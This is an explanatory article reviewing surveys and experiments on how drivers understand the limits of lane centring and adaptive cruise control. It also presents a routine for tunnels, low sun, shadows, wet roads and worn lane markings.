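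Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 3,466 American drivers in August and September 2025. All of them had recently driven a car with lane keeping assist, adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set gap to the car ahead) or lane centring, the continuous steering that Level 2 systems use to hold the middle of the lane. They marked 28 statements as true or false, 12 of them about lane centring. Three of those 12 deal with light, weather or visible lines:

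- sun glare may affect the system (true)
- the system will work correctly if the driver can see the lane lines (false)
- weather and poor visibility don't affect the sensors (false)

No statement mentions tunnels, darkness or worn paint.

Owners who had bought their cars new judged 66.8% of the lane-centring statements correctly, and those who had bought used cars 67.2%. Guessing alone gives about 50%. If drivers know a share *k* of the answers and guess the rest, then

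score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 2

A score of 67% gives a *k* of 34%, so these owners may have known only about a third of the answers. That share could be higher if they confidently believed some wrong answers instead of guessing. The scores cover all 12 statements together, so they don't show how many people knew about glare.

The drivers' confidence in their lane-centring answers averaged 64% of the maximum for new-car buyers and 62% for used-car buyers. The closeness of these figures to the scores doesn't show that the drivers judged their own knowledge well, because someone who knew nothing and admitted it would have 0% confidence and still score about 50%.

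Older surveys found similar gaps in drivers' knowledge. McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018) surveyed more than 1,200 vehicle owners. Of those with automatic emergency braking, 33% did not realise that dirt, ice or snow could block its cameras or sensors, according to Shop Owner's *AAA Researches Vehicle Owners’ Experiences, Understanding Of ADAS*. An earlier survey summarised in *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* found that only 42% of owners of adaptive cruise control knew all three limits it asked about. The surveys' questions differ too much to show whether knowledge has improved since.

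Some owners don't know which driver assistance systems their cars have. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 Americans in mid-2025 about their cars, all from model year 2021 or later. The researchers included only models that a catalogue listed with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assist as standard. Of the owners surveyed, 17.1% believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control and 29.4% believed it lacked lane keeping assist.

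These owners would be surprised by a tug on the wheel beside a doubled line. The survey could not detect the opposite mistake, believing the car has a system it lacks, because every car in the survey should have had both systems. That mistake may be more dangerous, since the driver might wait for help that won't come.

Sellers seldom fill these gaps. In the 2025 survey by Mason and colleagues, 12% of new-car buyers and 6% of used-car buyers with adaptive cruise control recalled the seller explaining when the system might not work as expected. About half of the owners whose cars came with a manual had read what it said about each system. The report gives the same counts for owners who read about lane centring in the manual and for owners who tried to learn about it in any way. One set of counts is probably a copying error, so the survey is a poor guide to how many owners made no effort to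 learn.

### Why a correct answer may not help on the road

Someone answering a survey question about sun glare is told about the glare and can take a minute to think. A driver has to notice the glare, realize that it can affect the camera and act within seconds.

Suppose 70% of drivers know about a perceptual limit, 60% of those recognise the situation in time, and 80% of those respond correctly. Then only 34% of all drivers avoid the problem. Teaching the limit to 90% of drivers would raise this to 43%, but helping them recognise the situation could raise it further.

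In the test-track experiment by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle in plain view even though they had been told about the system's limits. Researchers could come closer to real driving by showing people short films of tunnels and worn lane lines, without naming the hazard, and asking them to press a button when they would take over.

### Mental models and what happens when they are wrong

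A *mental model* is a driver's idea of what a system can do, used to predict what the system will do next. A wrong model can still give good predictions for months. A driver who assumes that the car detects whatever a person can see will expect it to hold the lane wherever the driver can see the lines, but a driver who knows that the camera needs contrast will expect trouble on shiny wet asphalt, even in a place that no manual mentions.

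Better mental models can help drivers respond faster. Mason and colleagues cite a simulator study by Gaspar and colleagues (2021) in which drivers who understood adaptive cruise control better reacted faster in several situations that the system did not handle. Mohammad and colleagues add that accurate models can help drivers keep safer gaps, but that these benefits vary with the level of automation. A driver who understands cruise control well may still know little about how the car steers.

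In an AAA Foundation study, 90 people received a short overview of a driver-assistance system. The overview's tone and emphasis affected what they expected the system to do, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Overviews that stressed convenience and played down the system's limits could inflate expectations.

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, tracked such expectations over time. They gave each of 51 people a correct description of the system, an idealised one that left out its problems, or one that added problems that never occurred. The participants then drove a simulator three times within six weeks. The three groups' mental models grew more alike with experience. Trust rose steadily among the drivers given the correct description, but fell among those who discovered the problems for themselves.

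Experience can correct a driver's mental model of a system only if the driver notices the system's failures. In a survey reported in *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers*, 47% of drivers with a lane departure warning had received erroneous warnings, usually where markings were poor or covered. Those drivers had a chance to connect the false warnings with the condition of the markings. But a lane-centring system that loses a line for two seconds on a straight road may give the driver no sign of the failure.

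### Manuals, tutorials and practice

*User Education in Automated Driving* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019) compared an owner's manual, an interactive tutorial and a general description of the system. The 24 participants then used the automation in a simulator. Both the manual and the tutorial improved participants' understanding and operation of the system. With so few people in three groups, the experiment can't establish which of the two works better. Operating the controls correctly is also easier than recognising a failure.

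In *Should I take over?* by Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019), drivers who had read about their car's capabilities and limits made no better decisions about when to take over than drivers who had not. Those who had read the information still had to judge a particular road from a general description, as drivers must do with a manual's warning about tunnels.

Practice may help more. In *Fully Automated Driving* (2016), Payre, Cestac and Delhomme gave 69 drivers either a simple or a more elaborate practice session in a simulator. In a later emergency, drivers with more trust in the automation took longer to regain control, but only in the simple-practice group. The elaborate session may have taught trusting drivers to stay ready. The finding is a difference between two correlations in fairly small groups, so it needs repeating. The simulated car also needed no supervision, unlike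 a Level 2 car.

Drivers may not need to memorise a long list of a driver assistance system's limits. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) compared training on those limits with training on the driver's responsibility to monitor the system, and gave their conclusion in the title, *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*. This makes sense for unfamiliar conditions, since no list can cover every combination of sun, water and worn lane markings.

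Getting drivers to take any lesson is the bigger difficulty. At the end of their survey, Mason and colleagues offered 3,582 people a link to a five-minute guide to driver assistance. Only 397 (11%) clicked the link, and 156 (4%) opened any of the information. The researchers had planned to measure what people learned, but just 57 of the 973 who answered a follow-up survey about four weeks later had used the guide, too few to measure learning.

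They had also varied the invitation at random. A neutral message brought 14% of people to the guide, one stressing safety brought 10%, and one telling people how many statements they had judged correctly brought 7%. Perhaps a score such as 8 out of 12 reassured them, or they disliked being marked. Either way, a carmaker can't assume that drivers who learn that their knowledge is incomplete will want to learn more.

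Lessons inside the car may work better. Mason and colleagues describe a small road study by Greatbatch and colleagues (2025) that imitated renting or borrowing a car. Most participants used a quick guide and a tutorial in the vehicle, and said they would like the same when renting. A carmaker could also give the lesson when it becomes relevant. For example, once the car is parked, it could replay the moment when the camera lost the lane line, to show drivers a failure they had missed.

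Feedback given while driving has had mixed results. Tesla drivers in the month-long IIHS study may only have learned to silence the attention reminders, and Helldin and colleagues' uncertainty display helped drivers take over faster but also led them to look away more. Most training experiments test people on the day they are trained, so little is known about whether drivers remember the training months later.

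### Learning to look for hidden hazards

Training in hazard anticipation is older and better tested than driver assistance. It teaches people to look for clues to a danger that isn't visible yet, such as a lorry parked beside a pedestrian crossing, where it could hide someone stepping out. A widely studied version is RAPT (Risk Awareness and Perception Training), a short computer course in which learners mark where a hazard might appear in road scenes.

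Pradhan, Pollatsek and colleagues (2009) tested the training on real roads in *Can younger drivers be trained to scan for information*. Trained young drivers looked at the critical part of the scene 64% of the time, compared with 37% for untrained ones. The training also helped in situations quite different from those in the course. In *Long Term Effects of Hazard Anticipation Training on Novice Drivers* (2011), Taylor, Masserang and colleagues still found an advantage for trained drivers at least six months later.

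Looking in the right place doesn't necessarily prevent crashes. Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016) evaluated RAPT for NHTSA by following more than 5,000 newly licensed drivers in California. Over the next year, trained young men had a crash rate about 23% lower than untrained young men, but the training made no significant difference for young women. Nobody has convincingly explained why the results differed between men and women, so the 23% may overstate what a similar course would achieve elsewhere.

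These courses mostly deal with hidden pedestrians and vehicles at junctions. A driver who has learned to ask what a parked lorry might hide may also ask what lies beyond the white patch at a tunnel exit, since the skill is much the same. It is less certain that drivers keep this habit when the car steers, because they first have to be looking at the road. A course for Level 2 drivers could also teach them to consider, in each scene, whether the camera could lose track of the lane.

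### Whether knowledge and experience raise trust too far

*Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users* (Mason, Carney and colleagues, 2023) gives the best reason to doubt that experience with driver assistance teaches people how it works. The study surveyed 2,529 American adults and grouped them by how much they knew about driver assistance and how confident they were. People with weak knowledge and high confidence used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping most often. Owners of the systems were more confident than non-owners but no more knowledgeable.

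Of the respondents, 69% had a college degree, roughly twice the national share, although the researchers describe the sample as representative. The survey also can't show whether frequent use made people overconfident or confident people used the systems more. Still, its results fit the test-track finding that only drivers with high trust crashed.

In a survey of 2,032 people by the insurer AXA, 44% said that relying on driver assistance makes people less attentive, according to Dagens PS's *Allt fler missbrukar bilens säkerhetssystem* ("More and more people misuse the car's safety systems"). Nearly half of those aged 18 to 24 had used driver assistance so they could do something else, such as scroll on a phone or eat.

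Many other drivers trust lane keeping too little to use it. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) collected almost 13,500 responses across Europe. About 31% of drivers switched lane keeping assist off, compared with 13% for adaptive cruise control. They were least satisfied with it on country roads and in bad weather, which suggests they had noticed some of its limits. A driver who leaves it off everywhere loses its help on the roads where it works well.

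Whether knowledge raises trust seems to depend on what people know. In *New and used vehicle buyers' awareness, understanding, and trust* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2023), buyers who could describe what a system does trusted it more. In the 2023 survey by Mason and colleagues, people with a strong understanding trusted the systems less than people with a weak one. Both groups understood the basic functions of adaptive cruise control, and they differed mainly in how well they understood its limits. A lesson that covers only the benefits and controls may therefore raise trust without making drivers more careful.

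In Beggiato and Krems's experiment, however, trust also grew among drivers who had heard about the problems from the start. Growing trust isn't harmful if drivers still expect the system to fail where it does. A driver who trusts lane centring on a dry motorway and distrusts it at roadworks has learned more than one who moderately doubts it everywhere. A training trial should therefore measure trust separately for each condition.

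### A routine based on what the driver can see

Drivers can use clues from the road to judge when the camera's picture is likely to be poor. The table contains a routine based on six of these clues. There is often good evidence that the conditions cause trouble, but no trial has tested whether drivers who follow the whole routine have fewer crashes.

| What the driver sees | What to do before reaching it | Support |
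|---|---|---|
| Tunnel portal | Take off sunglasses, switch on headlights, lengthen the gap, slow early, look into the tunnel, hold the wheel | Good evidence of the hazard; the steps are expert advice |
| Sun near the horizon ahead | Lower the visor, slow down, lengthen the gap, steer without assistance | Good evidence that glare hides things; switching off is expert advice |
| Barred shadows | Check the mirror, hold the wheel, be ready for unexpected braking | Limited: simulated scenes and owners' complaints |
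| Wet shine | Slow down, double the gap, hold the wheel | Strong for speed and gap; moderate for lane keeping |
| Doubled or missing lines | Switch off steering assistance, look further ahead for signs and the road edge | Strong evidence of failures; switching off is expert advice |
| Lane display flickers or vanishes | Steer at once and keep steering until the road improves | Moderate: the signal is often false, but steering costs little |

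Slowing down has the firmest support because it follows from physics. A car that needs 97 metres to stop from 100 km/h needs 69 from 80 km/h, whether the hazard is a stopped lorry in the glare or a queue inside a tunnel. Drivers should ease off early and gently so that the traffic behind has time to react.

Britain's Highway Code advises a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads and at least four when the road is wet. At 100 km/h, these gaps are 56 and 111 metres. A four-second gap is also sensible in low sun and at tunnel portals, although for those conditions it is advice rather than a measured threshold. In dense traffic, other drivers will move into the gap, and the driver then has to drop back again.

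Timing matters most for switching assistance off. About ten seconds before a tunnel, the driver can still find the control in good light and feel the steering respond. If there isn't time to switch it off calmly, it is better to hold the wheel firmly and steer than to search for a button.

The advice to switch off applies to lane centring and adaptive cruise control. Automatic emergency braking should stay on, because it might still help and the driver doesn't have to do anything. In a long tunnel with clear lines and steady lighting, lane centring may work well once the car is past the entrance, so switching it off isn't always better. No study has compared leaving it on with switching it off in such tunnels, so a driver who leaves it on should at least keep both hands on the wheel until the car is well beyond the exit.

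Low sun is predictable enough to plan for. A fist held at arm's length covers about 10 degrees of sky, so a passenger can use one to check how high the sun is. At 50 degrees north, the sun takes about an hour to climb from the horizon to that height in March and an hour and a half in December. Leaving later or choosing a road that runs in another direction avoids the problem. A clean windscreen helps both the driver and the camera behind it. When the sun is behind the car, the driver sees well but oncoming drivers may not, so it is a good idea to use headlights.

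Drivers should be more cautious about shadows. If the car brakes where bars of shadow cross the road, the driver should look for a real obstacle before overriding the brakes. Shade beside bright asphalt can hide a cyclist or a pothole from the driver as well as from the car. On a wet road at night, the driver should look for the road edge and the signs instead of following the brightest streak of reflected light.

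The most direct evidence is on roadworks and worn paint, and it comes from recordings of production cars. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which ambiguous merges required more steering than lane keeping could provide. A driver who sees old and new lines together, or a lane that splits, should decide early which path is right and steer along it. Following the car ahead is a poor substitute because its driver may be confused too.

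Most of the routine works just as well without driver assistance. Drivers of older cars still have to adapt to the dark, look past the glare and find the lane on a shining road. They can ignore the lane display and the advice about switching assistance off, but ordinary cruise control should also be off before a tunnel or a wet stretch, so that the car slows when they lift their foot off the accelerator. Because they are already steering, they will usually notice sooner that the lane line has disappeared.

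Drivers with a lane display should learn its symbols while parked. *Warning signs* (Awan, 2025) reports a British survey by Warrantywise in which nearly half of drivers did not understand basic warning lights for systems such as lane assist. Warrantywise sells car warranties, so this is weak evidence, but checking the symbols in the manual takes only a few minutes.

A lane on the display doesn't prove that the car is detecting the markings well. Even where something hid the markings, the cars studied by Yang and colleagues showed "not detected" in only about 30% of seconds, compared with 20% where the markings were clear. A driver who can't make out the lines should steer, even if the display shows a lane.
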